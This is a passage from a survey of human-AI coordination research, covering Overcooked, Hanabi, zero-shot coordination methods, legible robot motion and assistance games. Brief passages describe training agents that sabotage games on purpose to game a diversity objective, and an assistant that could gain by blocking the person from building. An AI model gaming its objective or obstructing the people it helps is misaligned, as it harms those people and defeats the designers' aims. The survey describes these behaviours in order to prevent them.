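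The two explanations are also hard to separate completely. An agent that has practised recovering from a head-on meeting in the ring has, in effect, learned to cope with a partner who follows the other convention. Even agents that have practised in many kitchens can develop different habits. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, trained self-play agents on a wide range of layouts and then put them in the same situation in Counter Circuit, holding an onion just below a pot. Some preferred to move left, and others to move up or use the pot. (Training with varied partners is one remedy for this.)

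A small gap in the table doesn't show that an agent can work well with people, either. Gessler and colleagues tried the agents that Carroll and colleagues put online, including those trained with a human model. In Cramped Room, where agents trained separately cooperate almost perfectly, the online agents stopped making progress when a person left plates on several counters. Some stood in a corner, and others kept picking up the same onion and putting it down.

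### Kitchens where only one chef knows the recipe

To build tasks that do need conventions, Gessler and colleagues limited how far each chef can see and added several recipes. In many of the new kitchens only one chef can see which recipe to cook, and serving the wrong dish can cost points. There are three kinds of task:

- In grounded coordination, the informed chef can press a button that shows the partner the recipe, at a small cost. Self-play agents avoid the cost by inventing a code, such as putting a certain ingredient on the middle counter, which means nothing to a new partner.
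- In test-time protocol formation there is no such button, but both chefs learn whether a delivery was correct. They have to work out a code during the game, so no fixed strategy will do.
- In demo cook, the informed chef can start the dish, and the partner has to understand that the first ingredient in the pot reveals the recipe.

Gessler and colleagues found that none of the methods they tried closed the gap, and concluded that the field needed new algorithms. In November 2026, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues showed in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* that general-purpose language models could close much of it. They asked each model to write a program that would play well with independently written partners. Every run started afresh with a differently worded prompt, and the model had up to two hours to improve its program, using only games between copies of it as feedback. The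 table shows average scores in the simpler version of each task.

| Task | Self-play agents, with themselves | Self-play agents, cross-play | Trained on more states, cross-play | Programs by Claude Fable 5.1, cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded coordination | 154 | −55 | −17 | 134 |
| Test-time protocol formation | 145 | −81 | −55 | 172 |
| Demo cook | 172 | 36 | 112 | 196 |

Training on more states helps a lot in demo cook, but cross-play scores stay below zero in the other two tasks. The language models' programs, by contrast, signal which convention they will use, check whether the partner is following it, and try another if not. When Chirra and colleagues prompted the models only for the highest self-play score, the gap between self-play and cross-play widened again, and it was larger for the more capable models.

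Two runs of one language model share much of their background, like two people from the same town looking for each other in New York, so matching focal points may explain part of this success. Memorised solutions probably explain less of it. GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six new kitchens, yet its programs beat every earlier method in cross-play. Programs by different companies' models also worked well together. Models trained on human writing might share some focal points with people too, but Chirra and colleagues did not test the programs with human partners.

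### The conventions people already have

A drop in score when partners change can show that agents relied on a convention, but it doesn't identify the convention or show whether people use it. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI*, looked for conventions in Hanabi more directly. Whenever someone plays a card, one can calculate how likely the play is to fail, given only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. If players fail less often than calculated, they have probably learned more from their partners' hints than the literal content. The measure is imperfect because a partner who simply tends to give hints about playable cards also produces this difference.

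In 425 games from an online platform, people's plays failed 26 percentage points less often than the literal calculation predicted. The difference was under 2 points for agents trained to read hints only literally and 22 points for agents trained to read the most into them. The latter scored higher than the average human game despite the smaller difference, so the measure does not just reflect skill. People and agents differed most over hints that point to a card other than the one they touch. Only about 4 per cent of people's plays came right after such a hint, but these failed far less often than the literal calculation predicted. None of the agents had learned to use hints in this way.

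The people in these games learned such hints from the platform's community, which publishes its conventions and teaches them to newcomers. Chirra and colleagues gave the beginners' rules to the language models and paired the resulting programs with a bot that plays by them. Claude Fable 5.1's programs then averaged 20.3 with the bot, up from 14.9 and close to the 21.1 that the bot scores with a copy of itself. An agent from an earlier method designed to avoid arbitrary conventions scored 24.1 with itself but only 5.2 with the bot. A factory that has written down who keeps to which side of the aisle can also give its robots the rule. Few households have written down their conventions, so a robot there has to learn them from the people it works with.

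## Preparing a robot for partners it has not met

A robot new to a home shares no history with the people who live there, so it has no precedents to follow. Researchers call the ability to work well with a new partner from the start zero-shot coordination. A designer can keep the robot from relying on arbitrary conventions, train it with many kinds of partner, make its plan easy for people to understand, or let it infer the person's plan during the task.

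### Avoiding arbitrary choices

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, describe a game in which two strangers each pull one of several levers. They earn 1 point if both pull the same lever and nothing otherwise. With $n$ identical levers, this is the corridor problem with $n$ conventions instead of two. Suppose matching on one of the levers earns only 0.9. Two copies of an agent can still score 1 by settling on one of the other levers, but a stranger can't know which. Strangers who each pick a 1-point lever at random average $1/(n-1)$, which is 0.11 with ten levers. If both instead choose the one lever that is different, they earn 0.9.

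Other-Play, the training method that the paper introduces, leads agents to the 0.9 lever by changing what self-play maximises. *Learning Intuitive Policies Using Action Features* (2022) writes the new objective as

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\, J\big(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)\big).$$

Here $J$ is the average score, and $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ are the two players' parts of the policy. $\Phi$ is the set of the game's symmetries, the relabellings that leave the payoffs unchanged, and $\phi$ is drawn at random from $\Phi$. An agent that always pulls lever 3 is now paired with a copy whose levers have been randomly relabelled, so the two match only $1/(n-1)$ of the time. The 0.9 lever stays the same under every relabelling. Because only the objective changes, a designer can add Other-Play to any self-play algorithm.

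In the corridor, the relabelling swaps left and right half the time, so an agent passes its partner half the time, whichever side it prefers. With 1 point for passing and −9 for a collision, keeping right averages −4. Stopping scores 0, so Other-Play would make the robot stop, which is sensible with a complete stranger. But if 95 per cent of people in the building keep right, keeping right averages 0.5. Other-Play would still make the robot stop, because it treats the two sides as interchangeable. People often favour one of several options that a task's rules treat as equivalent. A robot can lose a lot by ignoring such habits, as the Hanabi agent did when it avoided arbitrary conventions and then played with a bot that uses human ones.

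Other-Play also needs a list of the symmetries in advance. Gessler and colleagues point out that no single list covers Overcooked, because the symmetries depend on the kitchen. When they applied the method, they permuted two ingredients by hand.

Even with the right list, several policies can be equally good. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) proved in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that Other-Play can be suboptimal in a two-stage lever game unless every training run ends in the same class of equivalent policies, and they added a tie-breaking rule. Something similar could happen in the corridor if the same two partners meet twice. After a successful first pass, "repeat what worked" and "both switch sides" work equally well, and swapping left and right doesn't turn one into the other. Other-Play alone gives no reason to prefer repeating, though most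 people would probably expect it.

### Training with many kinds of partner

Another approach is to expose the robot to many conventions its partners might have. Fictitious Co-Play, which Strouse and colleagues introduced in 2021, trains several agents by self-play from different random starting points and saves copies from early, middle and late in training. A final agent then learns to play well with the whole pool of copies. The early copies represent less skilled partners, and copies from different runs represent partners with different habits. The method needs no recordings of people, but the pool contains only conventions that happen to arise in self-play.

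CoMeDi, the method in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023), searches for conventions missing from the pool by adding agents one at a time. Training rewards each new agent $\pi_n$ for scoring well with itself and badly with $\pi^*$, the existing agent it is most compatible with. In the corridor, if the first agent keeps right, a second agent that also keeps right scores 1 both with itself and with the first, a difference of 0. An agent that keeps left scores 1 with itself and 0 with the first, a difference of 1, so training favours it.

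An agent can cheat at this. It might put a plate in an odd place at the start, and if its partner doesn't respond as a copy would, ruin the game on purpose. It then looks like a new convention although it cooks exactly as the old one does. Sarkar and colleagues prevent this with mixed-play, in which a game starts with a random mixture of moves from both kinds of pairing and turns into self-play without warning. Sabotage then lowers the agent's own score. The full loss is

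$$\mathcal{L}(\pi_n) = -J(\pi_n, \pi_n) + \alpha J(\pi_n, \pi^*) - \beta J_M(\pi_n, \pi^*),$$

where $J_M$ is the mixed-play score. They tried it on a game in which two players on a short beam try to land on the same spot. With $\beta = 0$, a player stepped off the beam, which ends the game with a large loss, in 16 per cent of cross-play games. With $\beta = 0.5$ nobody did. With $\beta = 1$, the new agent went back to playing exactly like the old one in 24 per cent of games.

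Twenty-five people then played Overcooked in Coordination Ring, the loop-shaped kitchen. They averaged 3.68 with an agent trained on CoMeDi's pool, 2.48 with one trained without mixed-play, and 2.08 with a self-play agent. The average with an expert human partner was 3.25. The researchers also classified players by which of the pool's eight conventions they mostly followed, and 20 of the 25 followed the first, which is the one plain self-play finds. Yet the self-play agent scored lowest, so learning the most common convention was not enough. None of the players followed one convention throughout, and CoMeDi's advantage probably came largely from handling their departures from their usual convention.

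### Three answers from 2026

Zhang and colleagues vary the kitchen as well as the partner. They build a pool of partners much as Fictitious Co-Play does, then train the final agent with that pool, using randomly generated layouts at both stages. The final agent also learns to predict the next state of the game, which it can do well only if it anticipates its partner's actions. In a simple test where two agents must meet at one of two goals, agents trained by self-play on varied layouts could handle new goal positions. When the partner was new as well, they scored about half as much as agents trained with the combined method, so varying the layout alone did not prevent conventions from forming.

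Seventy-three people each played one 200-step game with each of six agents, in either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. The combined agent had not trained in either kitchen, while four of the other five agents had. It still had the highest average score, and people rated it more adaptable, less frustrating and less often in the way. It also adjusted to its partner's skill. At one point in Coordination Ring, it tended to put its onion in the nearest pot and let a well-trained partner finish the soup. With a poorly trained partner, it tended to walk to a pot that needed only one more onion, so that at least one soup would start cooking.

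This takes a generator of kitchens and 3 billion training steps for each agent. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, used a hundredth as many steps, 30 million, and left the kitchen unchanged. They penalise a practice partner for coming near a chosen state $\tilde{s}$:

$$\tilde{r}_t = r_t - \alpha\,\frac{1}{\lVert s_{t+1} - \tilde{s} \rVert + \epsilon}.$$

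The partner still has to cook, so it learns a detour around the blocked state, and each blocked state leads to a different detour. The robot's policy trains half the time with these partners and half with copies of itself, and never learns which state is blocked. Blocking the spot where the plates are would produce a useless partner, so the method gradually reduces the chance of choosing states that would greatly hurt the team's performance if blocked.

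The table shows some of the scores, first with a copy and then in cross-play.

| Training method | Counter Circuit | Coordination Ring | Forced Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 158 / 32 | 287 / 41 | 200 / 10 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 103 / 107 | 159 / 166 | 128 / 140 |
| Self-play in several kitchens | 82 / 52 | 203 / 175 | 112 / 81 |
| State blocking | 246 / 168 | 333 / 316 | 193 / 160 |

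Fictitious Co-Play almost closes the gap between the two scores, but partly because its agents are mediocre even when paired with copies of themselves. The size of the gap is therefore of little use without the score. Scores from different papers also aren't comparable. Self-play agents trained by Gessler and colleagues averaged 138 in cross-play in Forced Coordination, while those trained here averaged 10.

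Forty people played 35 one-minute games each, with seven agents in five kitchens, without knowing which agent was which. The agent trained with state blocking scored highest in every kitchen, had the fewest collisions per delivery, and got the highest coordination ratings from the players. Some of its lead may come from tuning, because Kang and colleagues chose its settings separately for each kitchen.

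Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, argue that variety is not enough, because no pool can cover everything people do and an agent that tolerates everyone may settle for mediocre teamwork. While building their pool of teams, they reward actions that make a useful follow-up by a teammate more likely. They then train a model to estimate how closely the current game resembles each team $m$ in the pool, as a probability $p_t(m)$. If $S(m)$ is that team's normalised score, the current game has quality

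$$Q_t = \sum_m p_t(m)\,S(m),$$

and the final agent earns a bonus whenever $Q$ rises over the next few steps. It learns to nudge its partners towards patterns that worked well in training.

Ten of the 30 participants played alone with the agent, and the other twenty played in ten pairs with it as a third chef. In a kitchen that requires a long chain of handovers, single players averaged 251 points with this agent, compared with 217 and 174 with two agents trained only for variety. In the three-chef version of Forced Coordination, teams averaged 479 points with this agent, compared with 435 and 423 with the other two. Only these four of the twelve comparisons showed significant differences. People in the three-chef games trusted their human teammate more than any of the agents.

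The three papers disagree about what a robot needs to practise. Zhang and colleagues emphasise unfamiliar kitchens, Kang and colleagues emphasise purposeful detours in a familiar one, and Sheng and Paleja emphasise recognising good teamwork and steering towards it. No experiment has compared all three. Kang and colleagues tested self-play in varied kitchens, but they used only five, so its weak result is little evidence about training on thousands. Zhang and colleagues' measurements count against the idea that more variety is always better. They measured how much the agents in each of four pools differed, on average, in their choices of action. CoMeDi's pool had the highest average, 0.43, and their own had the lowest, 0.30, yet their final agent did best with people.

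For a robot that will work in one known workplace, state blocking seems the better choice, because it takes few resources and was tested in the same kitchens used for training. A robot for many homes has more to gain from varied layouts. Steering needs more caution, since it rewards the robot for changing what people do. That helps if they want a high score, but these pools leave other cases untested, because every partner wants to deliver soup and none has a hidden preference.

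### Making the robot's plan readable

A robot can also help the person predict it. Dragan models an observer who infers the robot's goal in the way that Liu and colleagues' robot inferred a person's. The observer starts with a belief $b_H(\theta)$ about the robot's goal $\theta$, expects roughly efficient behaviour, and updates:

$$b_H'(\theta) \propto b_H(\theta)\,\exp\big(R_R(x^0, \mathbf{u}_R; \theta)\big).$$

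A legible robot picks the motion $\mathbf{u}_R$ that makes $b_H'$ as high as possible for its true goal.

Suppose two bottles stand 40 centimetres in front of a robot's gripper, one 10 centimetres to the left and the other 10 to the right. The observer applies the same reasoning to a partly finished reach, so each bottle's probability is proportional to $e^{-0.5\,d}$, where $d$ is the gripper's remaining distance to that bottle in centimetres. If the gripper heads straight for the right-hand bottle, the observer gives that bottle a probability of 0.69 once the gripper has moved 10 centimetres forward. If the gripper first moves diagonally, so that the bottle is straight ahead of it after the same 10 centimetres of forward movement, the probability is 0.95 and the full path is only 7 per cent longer. An even wider swing would raise the probability further, so the designer has to limit the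 detour.

A robot's motion can reveal its priorities as well as its goals. Dragan describes a self-driving car that conveys its driving style by showing the passenger a situation in which its best move is to merge closely in front of another car. The passenger can then tell that the car puts efficiency ahead of caution. The perfect collaboration model assumes that the person already knows the robot's reward, and this kind of demonstration helps when the person does not.

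When a task has several steps, the person may need to know the order of the robot's jobs. Dragan defines the $t$-predictability of a plan as the probability that an observer who has seen its first $t$ steps would give to the rest:

$$P_H\big(\mathbf{u}_R^{t+1:T} \mid x^0, \mathbf{u}_R^{0:t}\big).$$

Suppose a robot has to do jobs A, B and C, and an observer thinks the probability of each order is proportional to $e^{-\text{cost}}$. The order A, B, C has a cost of 10 and A, C, B has a cost of 10.5, so an observer who sees the robot start with A is only 62 per cent sure that B comes next. B, A, C has a cost of 11 and B, C, A has a cost of 15, so an observer who sees it start with B is 98 per cent sure that A comes next. B, A, C is therefore easier to predict than A, B, C, but its cost is one unit higher. The observer's certainty depends only on how the remaining jobs might be ordered, so the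 cost of the first job cancels out. A robot that maximised this certainty alone might start with something very wasteful, which is another reason to limit the cost.

In user studies that Dragan summarises, people recognised a robot's goal sooner when it exaggerated its motion, and found it easier to coordinate with robots whose plans were more $t$-predictable. The summary gives no effect sizes. Yang and Mavrogiannis's trials provide firmer evidence for a related idea. Their carrying robot succeeded more often when it swung wide early.

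Readable motion needs no training partners or recordings of people. But it only works if the person is watching, has time to react, and expects the robot to behave efficiently. The person also has to adapt to the robot, which is unfair if the robot's plan suits only the robot.

### Inferring which plan the person is following

A robot can adapt to a new partner by estimating from the person's movement which equilibrium they have chosen, as in *Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games* (Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2020). The agents have separate goals and costs, though all want to avoid collisions. The method therefore doesn't require a shared reward, but the robot must know everyone's costs.

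The robot first solves the game many times from random starting strategies, which yields a collection of equilibria, and gives each one a weight. At every step it predicts where everyone would be under each equilibrium, compares the prediction with where they are, and multiplies that equilibrium's weight by the probability of the difference. It then plays its part in the equilibrium with the highest weight.

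The corridor has two equilibria. Suppose the first predicts that the person will be 10 centimetres to their right after a step, the second predicts 10 centimetres to their left, and people's positions vary around the prediction with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. If the person is 5 centimetres to the right, the first prediction is $e \approx 2.7$ times as likely to be correct as the second, and its probability rises from 0.5 to 0.73. If the next step deviates from the predictions in the same way, that probability rises to 0.88.

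The number of equilibria grows quickly with the number of agents. When three agents cross paths, Peters and colleagues found eight. In two, everyone circles in the same direction, and the other six are the possible orders of passing. In 100 simulated encounters, all three agents met their objectives better when the robot inferred the equilibrium than when it stuck to one chosen at random. The robot could update each of its 50 candidate solutions in just under 2 milliseconds, fast enough to replan every tenth of a second. With five agents and up to 150 candidates, a plan took 3.2 seconds on average, which is too slow for a crowded hallway.

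The simulated people in these tests followed an equilibrium of the same game that the robot was solving, and they had already agreed on it among themselves. Real people may do neither. Bansal, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Framework for Nash Equilibrium Inference in Human-Robot Parallel Play*, tested a similar idea with real people as well as simulated ones. Two robot arms, one of them standing in for the person, each move a block to its own destination in a shared space. Each side wants to finish quickly, and a collision has infinite cost. The robot gives each equilibrium $a$ the probability

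$$p(a) \propto p_{\text{norm}}(a)\; p_{\text{person}}(a).$$

The first factor favours letting whoever can finish soonest go first. The second depends on whether this person has so far tended to go first or give way.

Bansal and colleagues tested their robot with simulated people who were selfish, cautious or followed the norm. They report that it had less than half the collisions of the best baseline and worked slightly faster. A defensive robot that waited for the person had the fewest collisions of all, but was the slowest.

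Six people then did the task with a gamepad, and the inferring robot triggered more emergency stops than either the defensive robot or a selfish one that always expected the person to yield. Over the six trials, stops became rarer with those two robots but increased and then levelled off with the inferring robot. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people learned to avoid a robot that always behaved the same way but found it hard to adjust to one that kept changing. The robot could also act faster than people could with a gamepad, and six participants were too few for significance tests. Despite these limits, the result is a serious warning that a robot that models the person as having a fixed personality can misread someone who is still learning about the robot.

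### Choosing among them

If the robot can talk and the task leaves time for a sentence, the robot should say what it is about to do or ask what the person prefers. Saying "I'll take the plates" requires no training and no model of the person. The other methods matter when talking would be too slow, too noisy or too frequent to bear.

In a brief encounter, such as passing in a doorway, the robot has little time to infer anything. It should follow a local habit if the designer has data showing that the habit is strong enough, given how bad a mistake would be. Otherwise, it should look for an option that stands out, as the 0.9 lever does, or stop. If the person can see the robot, it can also move early and clearly to one side.

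A longer task gives inference time to pay off. Suppose there are $k$ equally likely plans, and each observation makes the true plan $r$ times more likely relative to each alternative. The robot then needs about

$$\frac{\ln\big(9(k-1)\big)}{\ln r}$$

observations to be 90 per cent sure. With $r = 2.7$, that means three observations for two plans and five for eight. If the person has to commit sooner than that, the robot should make its own plan readable. If the same person will work with the robot every day, steady behaviour may be worth more than clever adaptation, at least until a larger study contradicts the gamepad result.

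Partner training suits tasks with too many possible plans to list, if the designer has a good simulator. The training happens beforehand, so it adds almost no computing time during the task. A designer who also has recordings of people could train the robot with a human model, as Carroll and colleagues did. None of the three user studies from 2026 included their agent, so it isn't clear whether a few hours of recordings would still be worth collecting.

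## Learning a reward that only the person knows

Training with varied partners and inferring the person's plan both help a robot that already knows which outcomes are good. A robot in a kitchen may not know this, because the person has decided to make soup and hasn't said so. In an assistance game, which describes this situation, the robot and the person still share a reward. The robot tries to maximise the person's reward and has to learn what it is while helping.

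### How the reward can be shared when the knowledge isn't

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the game by the list

$$M = \langle S, \{A^H, A^R\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle.$$

$S$ is the set of states of the world, $A^H$ and $A^R$ are the actions open to the person and the robot, $T$ gives the probability of each next state, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. $\Theta$ is the set of possible reward parameters. The game starts with a state and a parameter $\theta$ drawn from the distribution $P_0$. Both agents know $P_0$, but only the person sees $\theta$. At each step both observe the state, act, see each other's action and receive the same reward $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$. The robot doesn't see the value of this reward, and its policy can depend only on the states and actions so far.

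A robot can share the person's reward without copying their desires. It can infer from watching someone in the morning that they want coffee, but it shouldn't end up wanting coffee itself. In the game, the robot earns its reward when the person gets the coffee.

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes the person acts as they would if they were alone, while the robot watches. In an assistance game, the person gains if the robot understands them, so they have a reason to act in ways that show what they want. The robot also has a reason to learn this, and neither incentive needs a separate term in the reward.

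### Turning two agents into one planner

Bernstein and colleagues proved that planning for two agents with different observations is extremely hard in general. An assistance game is easier because $\theta$ is the only thing that one agent knows and the other doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to replace the two agents with one imaginary coordinator, who sees only what both agents see. At each step the coordinator picks an action for the robot and a rule for the person, such as "add tomatoes if you want soup, and wait if you want a sandwich". The coordinator then learns something about $\theta$ from the person's action.

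The coordinator faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a planning problem for one agent that can't see the whole state. This POMDP has $|S| \cdot |\Theta|$ hidden states. At least one optimal pair of strategies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about $\theta$, so neither agent has to remember how the robot came to that belief.

The number of rules is still a problem. A rule specifies the person's action for every possible $\theta$, so the coordinator has $|A^H|^{|\Theta|} \cdot |A^R|$ choices at each step. If the person and the robot have three actions each and there are six possible recipes, that is $3^6 \times 3 = 2187$ choices. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced them to the robot's three actions. The person knows $\theta$, so once the planner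 has a candidate plan for the robot, it can work out the person's best action for each $\theta$ and ignore every other rule.

Let a plan $\sigma$ consist of an action $a^R$ now and a further plan $v(a^H)$ for each thing the person might do. Its value in state $s$, if the parameter is $\theta$, is

$$\alpha_\sigma(s, \theta) = R(s; \theta) + \gamma \max_{a^H} \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)\; \alpha_{v(a^H)}(s', \theta).$$

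The planner works backwards from the horizon and picks the plan with the highest average value under the robot's belief. Malik and colleagues proved that this plan is as good as the one the full search finds. In a cooking task with two ingredients and three recipes, the planner cut the computing time from 394.5 seconds to 0.11 seconds. The full search ran out of memory with four recipes, while the planner solved the task with six recipes in 0.31 seconds.

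The change also lets the planner account for people who act imperfectly. If the planner averages over the person's likely actions instead of taking the maximum, it finds the best robot plan for, say, a noisily rational partner. The person must still consider, though not perfectly, how the robot will respond.

### Why acting alone is not the best way to be understood

Suppose a person is equally likely to want soup or pasta, and the robot has to fetch bowls or plates. Fetching the wrong ones reduces the team's reward by 10. The person's most direct first step goes towards both pots and leaves the robot 60 per cent sure of the right meal. If the robot is right as often as its confidence implies, the expected loss is $0.4 \times 10 = 4$. A detour to one side reduces the reward by 1 but leaves the robot 90 per cent sure, so the expected total loss is $1 + 0.1 \times 10 = 2$. Someone alone in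 the kitchen would never take the detour, but with this robot it is worthwhile if it reduces the reward by less than 3. A spoken answer that settled the matter would be better than either if it reduced the reward by less than 2.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general point with a person and a robot who make office supplies. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$, and $\theta$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The person makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

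When $\theta = 0.49$, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so a person who ignored the robot would make two staples. The robot would then guess that $\theta$ was about 0.25 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. This choice lowers the value of the person's own items by 0.02 but raises the value of the robot's by 4.1. In the best equilibrium, the person makes one of each whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 to 0.55), whereas a person who ignored the robot would do so only at exactly 0.5.

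In a simulated cooking task from Malik and colleagues, waiting can be the best way for a person to show a robot which meal they want. A sandwich needs one portion of meat and two of bread, and soup needs one of meat, one of bread and two of tomatoes. The robot starts with the meat. A person who wants soup then prepares tomatoes, while one who wants a sandwich waits for a step, because preparing bread would fit both recipes. These strategies always produced the right meal in simulation. When the person acted as if alone and the robot interpreted their actions that way, up to half the meals were wrong.

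In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) calculated how the benefit depends on the person's reliability, $\beta$, in a kitchen with four recipes. The table shows how often the team made the right recipe.

| Simulated person | Acts as if alone | Teaches, and the robot expects it |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 1$ | 24% | 29% |
| $\beta = 2.5$ | 38% | 70% |
| $\beta = 5$ | 46% | 97% |
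| Always picks the best action | 71% | 100% |

Teaching hardly helps when the person's choices are nearly random. The other entries in the right-hand column are a best case, because the simulated people teach exactly as the robot expects.

Malik and colleagues ran a pilot with 12 people and virtual robots. They told participants which robot expected to be taught and which expected to watch someone just do the task. The robot that expected teaching did better, but the difference across all the recipes was not statistically significant ($p = .08$). It was clear in the hardest version, which had five possible recipes. Ten of the 12 participants preferred the robot that expected teaching. Many said they had behaved the same way with both robots, and one described picking ingredients to rule out wrong recipes quickly. This suggests that some people teach without prompting, but the task lasted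 only two steps and ten participants had a technical background.

### Ten to the four hundredth possible houses

Exact planning works for a handful of recipes, but *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) uses a task with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. A person and an AI assistant build a house in a simplified version of the game Minecraft, on a grid of $11 \times 10 \times 10$ cells. Only the person knows the design. The team gains 1 point for each block that either of them correctly places or removes, and loses 1 for each mistake. The researchers tested the assistant on houses not used in training.

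The researchers first tried PPO, a standard trial-and-error learning method. Early in training, most of the assistant's blocks were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. With extra tuning, it built 7 per cent of the house. Part of that tuning rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks, which they warn could be dangerous. The assistant might gain by stopping the person from building, so that it could place the blocks itself.

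AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from choosing what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by searching ahead with the help of a neural network. AlphaZero needs to know the rules for scoring and for what happens next, but an assistant knows neither the design nor the person's next move. The network in AssistanceZero therefore has four outputs:

- how promising each of the assistant's actions looks;
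- how much reward is still to come;
- how likely each type of block is in each cell of the finished house;
- what the person will probably do next.

The search tries out actions, draws the person's replies from the fourth output, and uses the third to estimate the reward as an average over possible designs:

$$\hat R(h, a^H, a^R) = \sum_{\theta} R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)\; \hat p(\theta \mid h'),$$

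where $h$ is the history so far and $h'$ is the history after both actions. With a simulated person, this assistant built 27 per cent of the house and reduced the person's own building actions from 200 to 158.

The method finds a best response to a fixed model of the person, a more modest aim than finding the optimal pair of strategies, so its success depends on the quality of the model. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people over 18 building sessions. Models that simply maximised the reward built much faster than these people and predicted their actions badly. Models that imitated the recordings predicted well but built too slowly. A combined model, which searches for reward starting from the imitated behaviour, came close to people in both building speed and choice of actions, and the researchers used it to train the final assistant.

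With the simulated person, the AssistanceZero assistant built 26 per cent of the house, while two assistants trained more like today's language models built 2 and 3 per cent. The first of these predicted what a builder would do next and acted when it was confident, as code-completion tools do. The second started from the same predictions and then learned to imitate an expert human assistant.

In the study with people, each participant built one house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitating assistant, with the AssistanceZero assistant and with a human expert, in random order. They rated the imitating assistant's helpfulness at 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the human expert's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When someone removed one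 or two wrong blocks, it often removed the others.

This study is the best evidence so far that assistance games can work outside toy problems. Its comparison with imitation is weaker, because the imitation assistant had learned from only nine sessions with the human expert. The participants also had a specific house to build, so the study tested whether the assistant could discover a goal that the person already fully knew.

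### What an efficient method can guarantee

AssistanceZero comes with no guarantee, but *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves what is possible when a person and an assistant play a short game many times. In each round, the person acts on a preference, which may change between rounds. The assistant sees the action and responds, and then both see the reward. Over many rounds, the two have to work out what the person's actions should mean.

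If the person has ten possible preferences, and the person and the assistant have ten actions each, there are $10^{20}$ pairs of strategies, too many to try. The researchers avoid listing them by treating the assistant's strategy as a menu. The assistant has one response to each of the person's actions, and the person picks the combination of action and response that suits them best that day. A new combination helps only on days when it beats everything already on the menu, so each addition tends to help less than the one before. Mathematicians call this submodularity, and there are efficient methods for finding good menus when it holds.

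With these methods, the average reward per round approaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63 per cent, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which few computer scientists expect. This limit applies to the worst case, so a small problem such as a kitchen with three recipes may be much easier.

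Learning is slow. The total shortfall from the 63 per cent target grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$ over $T$ rounds, so halving the average shortfall takes 16 times as many rounds. If the robot and the person agree beforehand on a code for announcing changes of strategy, the total grows as $T^{1/2}$, and halving the average takes only four times as many rounds.

The guarantee also requires the person to follow an algorithm, which people don't do when they cook. But the roles in the proof may carry over to practice. The person changes strategy rarely, and the assistant adapts quickly when they do. The assistant can use many standard learning algorithms.

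### Working out the signal in one round

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* identifies games that a robot can solve while it works. In its example, one block sits on top of another, and the person adds a block before the robot adds one. The target is either a wide shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top. The team gains 1 point for each correct block and loses 1 for each wrong block.

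A person who ignores the robot has one good move for the wide shape, the side, and two equally good moves for the tall one. Let $b$ be the robot's initial probability for the wide shape. If the robot takes the person's moves literally, as those of someone working alone, then after a block at the side it calculates

$$P(\text{wide} \mid \text{side}) = \frac{b}{b + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

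When $b$ is below one third, this is below one half, so the robot puts its own block on top. If the person starts on top instead, the robot puts its block at the side. Either way the team builds the tall shape, and a person who wants the wide one cannot correct the robot with any move.

The paper's solution is to add another round of reasoning. A person who wants the tall shape and knows how the robot reasons does slightly better by starting on top, because that removes all doubt about the goal. A block at the side can then mean only the wide shape. In this example, each goal has its own signal, and signalling doesn't reduce the reward. The paper proves that one round of this reasoning gives an optimal pair of strategies whenever both conditions hold. The computing time grows only in proportion to the number of goals times the number of actions for each agent. The soup-and-pasta detour doesn't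 meet the second condition because it reduces the reward by 1.

The result comes from mathematics and a computed example, with no human participants, and it assumes that the person is almost perfectly rational. If the literal robot rarely deviates from its own best response and $b$ is low, the two first moves are worth almost the same to the person. A slightly careless person would then often choose the wrong one.

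### When the person isn't teaching

All these solutions require the person and the robot to follow compatible strategies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that their reduction treats both agents as programmable, which they call "clearly infeasible in reality", though they think it could help train people to be better teachers. The right signal can also be hard to guess. Waiting signals that the person wants a sandwich in Malik and colleagues' kitchen example, but soup in one that Fisac and colleagues describe, where the alternatives are soup and salad.

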